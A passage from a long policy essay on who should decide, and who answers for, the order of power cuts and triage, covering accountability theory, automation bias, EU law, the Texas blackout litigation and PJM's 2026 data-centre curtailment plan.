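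The optimiser would probably do better on the arithmetic, but the effect of the phone calls is harder to predict. Supporters of committees believe people would notice the compressor, but the Dutch and Washington teams provide little evidence for this because they worked from prepared files and never had to discover an error in one. There should also be a third group, in which controllers can change the optimiser's plan but must record a reason for each change. The utility would have good grounds to keep controllers involved if their changes reduced the harm, and grounds to let the optimiser act alone if the changes mostly moved outages from one street to another.

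## Who answers for the decision

If the optimiser did better in such a trial and the utility let it act alone, residents who lost power would still want somebody to explain why. A controller who never saw the list of feeders could not explain it, and the engineer who chose the formula might have left years before. Committees can have a similar problem when several people contribute to a decision and none regards it as their own.

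### What accountability requires

Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify his conduct to a forum, such as a court, parliament, auditor or professional body. The forum can question him and pass judgement, and he may face consequences. These can be as formal as a fine or as informal as bad publicity, but Bovens insists that they must be possible, since otherwise the actor is merely providing information.

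By this definition, a utility that publishes its list of feeders is not yet accountable for it, because nobody in particular has to examine it. Consulting residents beforehand is not enough either, because although they may influence the order of cuts, the utility does not have to defend the result to them after the blackout. Daniels and Sabin focused mainly on the kind of reasons a decision-maker gives, whereas Bovens asks who must give them and to whom.

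Responsibility is clearest when a named committee makes the decision. An optimiser can't be held responsible, since it has no conduct to defend and nothing to lose, so the utility has to name the people who approved its objective function and its data. A fixed priority order needs someone to defend it after the people who wrote it retire. South Australia gives this task to an office, the Technical Regulator, so there is always a current official to question.

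The three arrangements also differ in the reasons people can give for a decision. Committee members can explain why they spared one bakery and not another. The engineers behind an optimiser can explain a cut in exact dollar terms, but only using the costs and constraints they gave the optimiser. The people who set a fixed order can explain why hospitals come before shopping centres, but not why that order made sense on a particular night, because they never considered that night.

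None of the three automatically gives people a way to challenge a decision. German companies could have taken the load distributor to court, and families at a hospital using Pittsburgh's protocol can have a score checked. Households on a feeder usually have to wait for a regulator to investigate.

Ofgem, the British energy regulator, held companies to account after the blackout of August 2019, and they agreed to pay £10.5 million. The owners of the wind farm and the gas power station paid £4.5 million each because their plants had disconnected. A network company paid the remaining £1.5 million because it had reconnected customers before the system operator told it to. Nobody paid for the two hospitals that automatic relays cut off, because no rule had required anyone to spare them. Ofgem could still penalise companies despite the automation, but only where they had a duty and breached it.

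### The restriction at Aldgate

The mobile phone restriction in London on 7 July 2005 is a good test of what an inquiry can establish about a human decision. Access Overload Control let specially enabled phones connect and blocked the public. Only the Gold Coordinating Group, in which senior members of the emergency services directed the response, had authority to use it.

According to the London Assembly's *Report of the 7 July Review Committee* (2006), the ambulance service wanted public mobile phone access restricted around Aldgate station when the group coordinating the emergency response first met at 10.30 am. The group refused because the public might panic and because key staff might not be carrying enabled phones and would then be cut off too. At noon, City of London Police nevertheless asked O2 to close its network to the public within a kilometre of the station. O2 carried out the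 checks that the Cabinet Office required, which did not include calling the group, and the restriction stayed in place until 4.45 pm.

The committee did not get this account when it first asked the emergency services, in November 2005, whether anyone had activated the system. The services told the committee about the group's refusal, but it found out about the police request later. James Hart, the commissioner of the City of London Police, explained the decision in writing in February 2006, seven months after the bombings.

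Hart said that the senior officer in the control room had been losing contact with colleagues at the scene and did not know about the group's decision. He argued that the restriction had helped. An inspector at the Royal London Hospital, for example, could communicate with others only after it began. Sir Ian Blair, who led the much larger Metropolitan Police, told the committee that the decision had not been appropriate. Hart's force maintained that the officer had acted properly and in line with his training.

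The inquiry therefore met most of Bovens's requirements. Hart answered for an officer the report does not name, and the committee questioned the reasons and concluded that the police had acted outside the agreed command structure. It declined to judge whether the restriction had been operationally right, partly because its members had not heard the group's discussions. O2 could only estimate how many calls had failed, and nobody could weigh those calls against the inspector's.

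The committee could not punish anyone, but its criticism had an effect. In the London Assembly's *7 July Review Committee, follow-up report* (2007), a chief superintendent of the City force said he had reviewed the officer's instructions, found them "somewhat ambiguous" and corrected them. The officer's apparent defiance was therefore partly due to a fault in a written procedure. The London Assembly notes that in 2011 the coroner who investigated the deaths found that most of the committee's recommendations were in force and gave it much of the credit for the progress since the attacks.

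### Logs and remembered reasons

Supporters of automation can reply that a program would have left a better record. The London Assembly found that the ambulance service's timeline for the bombing at Edgware Road stopped at 9.21 am, although the last casualties did not leave until about noon. When the committee recommended that someone at each scene keep the records, the police and the fire brigade rejected the idea as unworkable. An optimiser can save its data, settings and output every time it runs, without taking anyone away from the rescue.

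Engineers can also rerun a program with one thing changed, which lets them explain a decision more exactly than most committees could. In the earlier example of four feeders, the program cut off A and C once the utility had protected the hospital on D and set the six-hour limit. Suppose a resident on feeder A asks why. If engineers remove the limit, the program cuts off B and C instead. If they restore the limit but remove the protection for the hospital, it cuts off only D. Feeder A lost power because the utility had adopted both rules, and either one alone would have spared it.

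People may not even know their own reasons. In an experiment that Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues published in 2005, participants chose the more attractive of two faces. The researchers then secretly swapped some of the photographs and asked the participants to explain their choice. Participants missed most of the swaps and gave reasons for preferring a face they had rejected. Choosing a face matters much less than choosing who gets a ventilator, and members of a committee can check one another. But the result is a good reason to distrust explanations written after the event, such as the one Hart wrote on his officer's behalf.

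A committee should record its reasons before it learns the outcome. Washington's triage teams do this on a form they sign for each patient. But the form cannot show whether another team, or the same team an hour later, would have decided differently.

To rerun a decision, engineers need the exact version of the software and the data it had at the time, including any readings that later proved wrong. Even a perfect rerun only shows that the program followed its instructions. Rerunning the British liver score, for example, would reproduce its treatment of cancer patients but wouldn't show why anyone thought the formula acceptable. Rerunning a learned policy reproduces its action but gives no readable reason for it.

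### Machines that nobody could predict

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that nobody can fairly be blamed for what some machines do. He held that people are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently. With an ordinary machine, somebody meets this condition. The manufacturer sets out what the machine will do, and an operator who uses it as described accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible for the defect. But when a machine keeps learning after installation, the manufacturer and the operator may both be unable to predict its behaviour.

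One of his examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so she misses a meeting and her company loses money. The building's owner gave no wrong command. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings in use and still performs well on average.

Matthias exempts programs whose contents people can inspect and correct, so his argument does not apply to a relay or an ordinary optimiser. It applies to learned policies, but less strongly if engineers finish the training before installation, because they can then test the finished policy. If the policy never cuts off a hospital in n simulated shortages, they can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate in similar shortages is below about 3/n. For 10,000 simulations, that is three in 10,000. Engineers who install the policy on that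 evidence knowingly accept a risk and can answer for doing so. The calculation does not cover shortages unlike those they simulated.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a handbook chapter, leaves open whether there is a responsibility gap. One objection to the idea of a gap is that somebody always decides to put the machine into service. Matthias accepts that a manufacturer may be to blame for selling a lift without a warning, but he believes society can't do without learning machines, because simpler programs can't handle the same tasks.

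That premise is doubtful for allocating electricity, because relays, rotas and optimisers already do this. So if a utility chooses a learned policy where one of these would have worked, a regulator can fairly ask its managers why. The premise is stronger for the stalled air-conditioner motors, where the system has only seconds to find a good response. There, a state might treat an unforeseeable mistake as an accident and compensate the victims from taxes or insurance, as Matthias says societies do when an accident is nobody's fault.

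### Many hands

Responsibility can disappear even when no learning machine is involved. Bovens discusses the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a decision that outsiders cannot tell who did what. He describes four ways for a forum to respond. It can hold the whole organisation to account, or only the person at the top, who then deals with subordinates internally. It can also hold every member responsible for everything, or judge each person by their own contribution.

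Judging each person separately is the fairest of these approaches, but also the hardest. In Adelaide in 2017, AEMO chose the size of the cut, two network companies passed on the order, and faulty software disconnected three times as much load as ordered. An optimiser involves more people: an economist estimates the cost of outages, someone keeps the list of hospitals, an engineer writes the constraints, and a supplier provides the solver. If the program cuts off a clinic that moved last year, each can truthfully point to someone else's part in the decision.

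If five committee members vote in secret on a factory's gas supply, none of them has to explain the result as their own decision. Bovens thinks collective responsibility can be appropriate for small bodies whose members really decide together, so it would suit a triage team of three better than a crisis staff of 65. A larger body could record how each member voted.

When a program makes the decision, it makes sense to combine two of Bovens's approaches. The utility answers to customers and courts as an organisation, so a household doesn't have to work out which employee made the mistake. Inside the utility, a named manager signs each version of the program's objective function and the list of protected customers. She might not have caused a particular error, but she would have to find out who did.

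### Whether human approval is control

A utility may prefer a controller to approve each plan so that a person is visibly in charge. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, explains why this can be unfair to the controller. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest person can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, protecting the technology and the people behind it.

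Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which remained full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the backup pumps. Early news coverage blamed human error. The operators had made the accident worse, but others had designed the misleading display, and managers had put up with a clogged pipe for weeks.

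Blame does not always fall on the nearest person. After the Adelaide blackout, the regulator traced the excess cuts to the software, not to the controllers using it. Elish studied well-known accidents to explain how blame falls on the nearest person, so her work does not show how often this happens. Still, a record that a controller pressed "accept" would look like proof that she made a decision, even if she had only 30 seconds to review 200 feeders.

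Ben Green of the University of Michigan makes a broader criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies from around the world and concluded that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies expect of them. He also argues that the promise of oversight can make officials more willing to adopt a flawed program. Green would require an agency to justify using the program at all, produce evidence that its proposed oversight works, and then put the plan to public review before using it.

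Experiments support his doubts. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced chose correctly only 20 per cent of the time and the most experienced 46 per cent. This tendency to follow a machine's advice too readily is called automation bias.

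People may accept advice too readily whether it comes from an algorithm or a person. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants did not follow an algorithm's advice more readily than the same advice from a human expert. If that is true of controllers, replacing the optimiser with an experienced colleague would not make them more critical of the advice they receive.

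The timing of automated advice also seems to matter. Ujué Agudo and colleagues (2024) gave people a simulated judicial task with an AI assistant that was sometimes wrong. Participants judged more accurately when they had to give their own answer before seeing the assistant's. Before the optimiser displays its plan, a utility could likewise ask controllers to mark any feeder they would refuse to cut.

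Whether a controller's approval improves the results depends on how many faulty plans she catches and how many good ones she spoils. Suppose an optimiser produces 100 plans, of which five contain a serious mistake. If she catches one of the five but introduces a mistake into three good plans, the total rises to seven faulty plans, and the utility can blame her for all of them. If she catches four and spoils only one good plan, the total falls to two. Few utilities could know which case applies to them without a trial like the one proposed above.

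Emery Roe and Paul Schulman, who spent years observing the control room of California's grid operator, argued in *High Reliability Management* (2008) that controllers often kept the grid running by improvising when formal plans did not fit. That is a reason to keep people involved, but this kind of judgement takes practice, which controllers lose if they only approve what a program proposes.

Answering for a decision requires accurate information. On 14 August 2003 the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, failed without warning. For more than an hour the controllers took the silence to mean that nothing was wrong, while three major lines went out of service. A joint American and Canadian task force concluded that cutting about 1,500 MW of load around Cleveland and Akron in time might have prevented the blackout, which affected some 50 million people. The controllers had the authority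 to make that cut but did not know it was necessary.

### European law

The European Union has two laws that might give people rights against an allocation program. One is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right under Article 22 not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A long power cut in winter could well count as such an effect.

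A program can rank feeders by total load, cost and past outages without using data about any identifiable resident. It selects a line to disconnect, and a household loses power because it is on that line. This makes it harder for residents to rely on Article 22 of the GDPR, and companies can't rely on it because the GDPR protects only natural persons. Article 22 is more likely to apply when a utility uses smart meters to disconnect or limit individual homes, since the program then uses each household's own records. Even then, national law can authorise automated decisions if it includes suitable safeguards.

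In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score automatically was itself a decision if lenders relied on it heavily. By the same reasoning, an optimiser's list of homes to disconnect might count as the decision if controllers almost always accept it. The ruling therefore weakens any argument by a utility that the decision is not solely automated because a controller approves it.

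The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems rather than personal data. Its strictest rules for permitted uses cover the high-risk purposes listed in Annex III. One such purpose is use as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, in road traffic, or in critical digital infrastructure. It is unclear whether an allocation program counts as a safety component.

The EU AI Act applies only to programs that count as AI, which a learned policy almost certainly does. The Act does not cover software that only carries out rules written by people, so it excludes relays. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines also leave out some established optimisation methods, so the Act may not cover an ordinary optimiser either.

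The system must also be a safety component, which the Act defines as a part that fulfils a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. The Act's introductory notes limit the term to systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function, such as water-pressure monitors. A program that cuts load to stop a grid from collapsing fits that description fairly well. A utility could argue that a program that only divides a known shortage among districts is part of normal operation, although a mistake might still cut off power to someone on a ventilator. Hospitals do not face this uncertainty because Annex III expressly includes systems for emergency patient triage.

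For high-risk systems, Article 14 requires developers to make effective human oversight possible. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system, and they must remain aware of automation bias. Another article requires the organisation using the system to give them the necessary training and authority. These duties address some of Green's concerns, but they may not prevent automation bias, since the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment were also trained and free to disagree.

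The EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of individual decisions based on most of the systems listed in Annex III, but excludes those for critical infrastructure. A household disconnected by an AI system therefore could not demand an explanation under the Act, although a patient ranked last by a triage program could. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. Those for Annex III systems now start on 2 December 2027 instead of in August 2026.

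### Lawsuits after the Texas blackout

In June 2023 the Texas Supreme Court ruled five to four that ERCOT, a private non-profit company, has sovereign immunity, which protects government bodies from most lawsuits. The majority regarded ERCOT as an arm of the state because it performs a public function under the control of the state's utility commission. The dissenting judges thought that a private company should not have this protection. The ruling covered two cases, one about payments between companies and the other about ERCOT's forecasts. Neither concerned the choice of who lost power in February 2021, but the immunity extends to compensation claims from people harmed by the blackout that month.

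Residents also sued the companies that generate electricity. In December 2023 an appeals court in Houston held that these companies owed retail customers no duty to keep supplying the grid, because they sell in a wholesale market and have no direct relationship with households.

The companies that run the power lines, such as Oncor and CenterPoint, chose which circuits to disconnect. Their state-approved terms of service largely ruled out claims for ordinary negligence, so customers alleged gross negligence and intentional nuisance. In June 2025 the Texas Supreme Court held that the facts alleged did not support either claim.

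These rulings made the problem of many hands a legal one. ERCOT, which had decided how much power to cut, was immune, and the wires companies that chose where to cut it were following ERCOT's orders. Political consequences came much faster. Within about a month of the storm, ERCOT's board had dismissed its chief executive and all three utility commissioners had resigned. Their departures may have eased some of the public's anger, but they did not require anyone to explain why one feeder had stayed dark for days while another had kept its supply.

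### The burden on the people who decide

Holding named people to account burdens them. Butler, Webster and colleagues (2022), in *Perspectives of Triage Team Members Participating in Statewide Triage Simulations*, studied the clinicians and ethicists who rehearsed Washington's triage procedure. In total, 41 people took part in the 12 sessions, which the researchers observed before interviewing 21 of the participants.

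Many participants found it hard not to feel personally responsible, even though the patients' cases were part of an exercise. One ethicist spoke of choices that carry "a very heavy, heavy moral price". Clinicians were used to arguing for their patients and gathering every relevant fact, but in the exercise they had to judge strangers from a short form. When unsure, several chose the more hopeful category.

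Some participants thought that struggling with the decision was valuable in itself. One emergency doctor expected to sleep better knowing they had wrestled with each case, and felt that just applying an algorithm would not honour the patient in the same way. This argument for human decisions does not depend on their accuracy, and it is unclear how much it would comfort a family whose relative died because the team judged wrongly.

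Participants felt less burdened when they reached a consensus or remembered that they were only one part of a larger process. A critical care doctor found the role easier to accept because the team only estimated each patient's chance of survival, and "the resource allocation happens in the next step". But the person who assigns the beds can say that she is only following the team's categories. Dividing the work this way protects team members from distress, but it can also leave a family with nobody who accepts responsibility for refusing the bed.

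Practice may ease the burden without that drawback. Catherine Butler reported in the University of Washington's *Clinicians grapple with decisions in crisis-care simulation* that several participants felt more confident about the role after rehearsing it, although nobody wants the job. The participants were mostly senior volunteers, so less experienced staff might find real triage even harder.

Fear of legal action adds to clinicians' distress. In April 2020 the lawyers Glenn Cohen and Andrew Crespo and the doctor Douglas White warned that an American clinician who withdrew a ventilator without the patient's consent could face a civil claim or even a homicide charge. They recommended that states legally protect clinicians who follow an approved protocol. Otherwise, a triage officer might leave a ventilator with a dying patient because withdrawing it is legally riskier than denying it to another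 patient.

The protection can easily become too broad. New York granted immunity that month to hospitals and nursing homes as well as their staff, and repealed the law a year later after critics complained that it shielded nursing homes from claims over poor care. A better rule would protect the individual and leave the institution liable. A triage officer or grid controller who followed the published criteria would not have to pay damages, but would still have to explain the decision to a review panel, which could retrain or remove anyone who ignored them. The hospital or utility would compensate people for its own mistakes, such as an outdated list of critical customers.

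## Who may set the order of priority, and what the public accepts

A review panel can check whether a triage officer followed the published criteria, but that does not settle whether the people who wrote them had any right to rank patients. Legitimacy is the right to make a decision that binds other people, and perceived legitimacy is people's belief that somebody has this right. One can exist without the other. A regulator may have clear legal authority to cut off a town whose residents believe it has none. A body may also propose a plan that most people would support but that it has no power to adopt. The second case fairly describes a 2026 dispute over data centres in the eastern United States.

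### PJM's plan for new data centres

PJM runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C. It is a private company, and its members, including utilities, power producers and large customers, elect its board. In July 2026 its auction for future supply fell 6,831 MW short of what it needed for 2028/29, according to the National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM's Reliability Backstop Auction* (2026). Demand was still growing, and PJM (2026) projected up to 70,000 MW of additional large loads by 2038.

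PJM's members voted on about two dozen responses, and only one won the necessary supermajority. It was a voluntary registry to match large customers with new generation. The board set it aside because it doubted that enough supply would follow, as E&E News's *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth* reported. On 13 August the board asked FERC, the federal energy regulator, to approve a plan of its own, the Interim Resource Adequacy Service. It would have worked like this:

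1. Utilities report every site with a peak demand of 50 MW or more to a registry, including its location and any backup generators.
2. A new site that has not arranged its own supply may connect anyway, but the uncovered part of its demand is the first to go in a shortage. If a 200 MW data centre brings 120 MW of new generation, the other 80 MW is uncovered.
3. When reserves run low, PJM tells each utility how much of this uncovered demand to remove. States and utilities identify the sites, which can switch to their own generators.
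4. Only then does PJM call on customers it pays to use less power. Cutting off households comes much later.

PJM's *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal* (2026) presents cutting power to new data centres first as a way to connect them quickly without making existing customers less secure. Tom's Hardware's *America's largest grid wants to cut power to new data centers first* adds that the rule applies to sites built after June 2027, that their owners would receive an hourly payment for each cut, and that PJM itself has no authority to disconnect a site.

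The best argument for a regional rule is that a shortage crosses state lines. Suppose two states of equal size are together 1,000 MW short because new data centres in the first state draw 1,000 MW that nobody has built supply for. If each state has to cut 500 MW, the first can cut power to half its new data centres and spare every home. The second has no new data centres, so 500 MW of homes and shops lose power there, although the state's regulators did nothing to cause the shortage. PJM's plan would have cut the whole 1,000 MW from the data centres in the first state.

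State regulators had made much the same argument. In November 2025 their regional association, the Organization of PJM States, proposed that utilities cut power to large customers without firm supply before cutting anyone else or using paid reductions, in line with each state's laws (OPSI (2025)). By June 2026 PJM was planning to leave the matter to voluntary state schemes. Several of the association's members objected that up to 14 separate responses would create a patchwork and make cuts to existing homes and businesses more likely (OPSI (2026)). PJM's August plan gave them much of what they wanted.

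### The federal ruling

On 9 October FERC accepted the registry and rejected the rest. Under American law, FERC oversees transmission between states and wholesale sales, such as a power station's sales to a utility. The states oversee retail sales to the customers who use the power, and most data centres are retail customers. The commissioners wrote that the Federal Power Act leaves retail sales "to the states alone", according to a passage from The Hill reproduced in SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026).

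FERC objected that some provisions of the plan seemed to place duties directly on retail customers and that the payment for curtailment looked like a retail rate. It also objected that other provisions seemed "to dictate which retail customers taking retail service will be curtailed", according to the order as quoted in T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers 'Maximum Gen Alert'*. PJM had tried to avoid this last objection by letting states and utilities choose the individual sites. But it had still decided that one kind of site would lose power before everybody else, which is the part of a priority order that people argue about.

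FERC's other ground was discrimination. If two 100 MW data centres stood on the same road, one opened in 2026 and the other in 2028, cutting either would relieve the grid equally and do about the same harm, yet PJM's plan applied only to the newer one. PJM could reply that the newcomer knew the terms, could avoid them by bringing its own supply, and had made the shortage worse by arriving. The last point is weaker than it seems, because a new housing estate also adds demand but isn't expected to bring its own supply. A fixed threshold would also have tempted developers to build sites just below it, at 49 MW.

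This ground may be easier to overcome than the first. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Practice* summarises the order as finding that the proposals either appeared to be outside FERC's jurisdiction or had not been shown to be fair. PJM could return with better evidence of fairness, but that evidence would not give FERC authority over retail customers. Nor would support from state regulators, because Congress set the limits of FERC's jurisdiction.

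Commissioner David Rosner agreed with the result but wrote separately that data centres without critical functions should lose power before ordinary customers. He asked state regulators for "clear rules for which customers should be curtailed first". Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers* also quotes his condition that such cuts should come only after voluntary, paid reductions have run out. PJM had put the cuts first. Rosner sympathised with the plan's main aim but disagreed with its order of cuts, which is some reason to want that order decided publicly.

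Under the ruling, the region's grid operator and states divide the work roughly as Australia's do. But an Australian minister must appoint someone to write the priority order, whereas Rosner could only ask. A state can set such priorities, as Texas did in a 2025 law that requires most new loads of 75 MW or more to be ready for disconnection when ERCOT orders load shedding. Texas had an easier task than PJM's states because ERCOT's grid lies inside one state and mostly outside FERC's jurisdiction.

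### What PJM and the states did next

After the ruling, PJM could count the large loads but could not cut their power before other customers', and it had few other options. Earlier in 2026 FERC had denied a complaint from PJM's market monitor, which sought to establish that PJM had the authority to turn large loads away. FERC said it was considering the issues in other proceedings (RTO Insider). In September it had suspended for five months PJM's plan to buy extra supply.

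On 16 November PJM filed a different set of proposals. Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, reports that PJM wants to study requests from large loads and new generators together in a single one-year review. The filing also proposes new transmission services, including a "non-firm" service that can be interrupted, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026). A data centre that signs up for non-firm service accepts its place in the order of priority, much as Chao and Wilson's customers do when they choose the basic contract. This approach may be legally safer because transmission falls under FERC's jurisdiction. PJM has asked for a start date of 16 March 2027, but FERC has not yet ruled.

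Five other grid operators filed their own plans in response to FERC orders from June. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) points out that FERC wanted these reforms to leave retail service and rates to the states. The reforms will therefore not produce a national priority order either.

Some states have begun to act, though mostly on supply and demand. Pennsylvania's governor has backed the idea that data centres should find their own power, according to Canary Media's *PJM wants data centers to bring their own power. Pennsylvania's on it*. From October 2027, New Jersey plans to pay households and businesses for letting utilities draw on their batteries, thermostats and car chargers at peak times. Regulators there estimate that a 3 per cent cut in peak demand could save about $60 million a year (T&D World's *New Jersey Joins Growing VPP Movement in PJM Region*).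 Such schemes make a shortage less likely, but they do not determine whether a data centre or a suburb should lose power first if one occurs.

### Emergency orders for backup generators

While FERC was considering whether PJM could put data centres first in line, the Department of Energy was already giving grid operators temporary authority over them through emergency orders under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act. In January 2026, during a severe winter storm, the department authorised ERCOT and then other operators to call on backup generators at data centres and other large sites. It gave PJM similar authority during a hot spell in May.

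Another followed within days of FERC's ruling. Warm October weather had coincided with planned maintenance at power stations. From 13 to 16 October, PJM could direct backup generators to run as a last resort before declaring the highest level of grid emergency. According to T&D World, the department estimates that more than 35,000 MW of backup generation is unused nationwide.

Ordering a data centre to run on its own generators has nearly the same effect on the grid as cutting its power. If a site using 80 MW switches to its generators, other customers can have the 80 MW. The data centre keeps running, so the order does not sacrifice one user for another as load shedding does. But many of these generators burn diesel, and the neighbours breathe the exhaust. A section 202(c) order that conflicts with environmental law expires after at most 90 days unless the secretary renews it.

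Accounts differ on whether PJM has ever used the power. Tom's Hardware states that data centres in the region "have been curtailed before" under the May order, but the order it describes only enabled PJM to call on them, and the article names no site and gives no figure for the load removed. T&D World, writing about October, likewise describes an authority but no use of it. This is weak evidence of an actual curtailment, and the orders are better understood as a reserve power until PJM or the department confirms its use.

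The secretary's legal authority is much clearer than PJM's was, and he answers to an elected president. But he can issue an order within hours, without asking the states or taking public comments like those FERC invited on PJM's plan. That is acceptable for a storm, but if he issues similar orders every season, data centres and their neighbours will in practice live under a priority rule set without public debate.

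### What people say they would accept

PJM's plan might well have been popular, since it put households ahead of new data centres. In *Exploring the Roles of Trust and Social Group Preference* (2022), Marco Lünich and Kimon Kieslich studied how far such sympathies shape people's views of a decision. They gave each of 1,602 people in Germany one of four descriptions of how COVID-19 vaccines might be allocated, in which either a human or an algorithm made the decision and either teachers or prisoners got priority.

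People considered the allocation more legitimate when it favoured a group they wanted to see vaccinated. This effect did not differ detectably between human and algorithmic decision-makers. People who generally trusted algorithmic systems more also rated the allocation as more legitimate. Lünich and Kieslich expected trust in the decision-maker to change how much the favoured group mattered, for instance by making people more willing to accept a result they disliked, but found no such effect.

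This suggests that a utility's campaign to build trust in its software would not win over people who object to its priorities. It also shows why perceived legitimacy is a poor guide to choosing the criteria. Prisoners attracted little sympathy, but they may have had a strong medical claim because they live close together and cannot avoid infection by staying at home.

Other experiments found that the decision-maker does matter, at least when no person is involved. In *Artificial Intelligence for Political Decision-Making in the European Union* (2020), Christopher Starke and Lünich asked 572 people about EU budget decisions made by politicians alone, by an AI system alone, or by both together. Participants thought politicians alone gave citizens the most say. They rated the joint arrangement about as highly as politicians alone on the quality of the process and its results, but tended to see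 the AI system alone as illegitimate in every respect.

The kind of task may explain some of the difference between studies. Min Kyung Lee reported in *Understanding Perception of Algorithmic Decisions* (2018) that people judged algorithms and human managers equally fair at tasks they saw as mechanical, such as scheduling shifts, but thought algorithms less fair at tasks that seemed to need human judgement, such as hiring. If Lee's result carries over to power cuts, residents might accept a program that rotates cuts among similar feeders, which resembles scheduling, but still want people to decide which sites to exempt, since that can mean choosing between a dialysis clinic and a water pump.

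In *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* (2022), Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman varied the details of companies' algorithmic decisions and asked people how legitimate they seemed. Notices and impact assessments, which companies commonly offer, generally did not help. A chance to appeal did help when the outcome was bad, but most of the benefit disappeared if the program had relied on an arbitrary or morally dubious factor, such as race or the day of the week. An appeal is difficult to offer during a two-hour blackout, but a utility could hear it afterwards and change its priority list before the next one.

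### From a questionnaire to a blackout

None of these four studies was about electricity, and even a survey about power cuts would leave much unknown. Survey participants read a few sentences and lose nothing, while someone whose flat has been without heating for nine hours may not know or care whether a program or a controller disconnected her feeder. The word "algorithm" also covers very different things. Someone who says in a survey that algorithms should never decide who loses power may have lived for decades with under-frequency relays, which cut off customers automatically, without hearing of them.

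Acceptance can also collapse once people see their own result. England cancelled its school-leaving exams in 2020 because of the pandemic. After consulting the public, the exams regulator used a statistical model to adjust the grades that teachers had proposed. On 13 August the model lowered nearly 40 per cent of the teachers' grades, and many pupils lost their university places as a result. Pupils protested, and the government abandoned the model four days later. A committee that lowered the same grades might have caused the same protests, so the case does not show that people reject algorithms as such.

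A utility could learn more from its own outages. After a rotating cut, it could randomly assign households to receive either a plain explanation of how it chose their feeder or only an apology. It could then compare how many people in each group complained, and how many cut their use when the utility next asked them to. Both messages would be true, so the utility could measure what people did after an actual loss of power without deceiving anyone. The trial could not easily compare human and automated decisions, though, unless the utility used both.

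### Rule by algorithm

The philosopher John Danaher would see a problem with letting a program decide even if such trials showed that people were content with it. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), he uses "algocracy" for a system in which algorithms structure and constrain how people take part in public decisions. He argues that a legitimate procedure must allow people to participate in it and to understand it. Relying on algorithms can reduce both, so it threatens legitimacy even when the results are good.

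The political philosopher David Estlund objected to rule by experts in *Democratic Authority* (2008), writing, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Even if a few people know best how to reach good outcomes, that knowledge alone does not give them the right to be in charge, because the people subject to their decisions may have reasonable grounds to reject their authority. Danaher extends this objection to algorithms, whose reasoning may be even harder for the public to follow.

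One could reply that unelected experts already make many decisions that most people can't follow. Central banks set interest rates, and engineers chose the frequencies at which Britain's relays cut off a million customers in 2019. In the PJM dispute, which involved no significant algorithm, the company's board overrode its members' vote and proposed who should lose power first. Residents of Ohio had no more say in that than they would have had in writing a program.

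The reply shows that the objection is to excluding people, and so applies to experts as well as algorithms. It does not show that algorithms are harmless, because excluding people is still a fault when experts also do it. An expert can also appear before a legislature, answer unexpected questions and lose her post. An optimiser cannot, so accountability falls to the people who approved its objective function.

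The strength of the objection depends on the kind of automation. A resident can understand a rota from one page. She can understand an optimiser's aim and constraints without following its search. A learned policy is the hard case because it gives her nothing comparable to read. Danaher considers several remedies, including human review and tools to help people understand algorithms, and doubts that any of them fully solves the problem. His doubts are most persuasive when a program sets the criteria. If people set the criteria in public and the program only does the calculations, much of what he wants to protect remains.

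### Letting the public set the criteria

*Scarce Resource Allocation During Disasters* (2018), by Lee Daugherty Biddison and colleagues, describes 15 half-day forums on allocating ventilators, held across Maryland before a pandemic made the question urgent. Some forums were for the general public and others for health and disaster workers, with 324 participants in all. Trained facilitators led small groups through six principles, including saving the most lives, drawing lots and serving whoever came first. Participants completed surveys before and after the discussion.

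Participants favoured patients who were likely to survive the illness and live long afterwards, but did not want these to be the only considerations. Their most important difference from expert guidance was over taking a ventilator away from a patient already using it. Many ethicists regard this as equivalent to refusing one in the first place, but participants were much less willing to treat the two alike. A utility might expect similar resistance to load shedding, which also withdraws a service already in use.

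The forums informed a framework for the state's hospitals, published in 2019, which ranks patients by a score with adjustments for particular circumstances. Their conclusions were not binding, and experts still turned the participants' views into numbers. People who spend half a day discussing ventilators are also unlikely to be typical of the state's residents. But the organisers learned early where a purely expert plan would meet opposition, and had time to respond.

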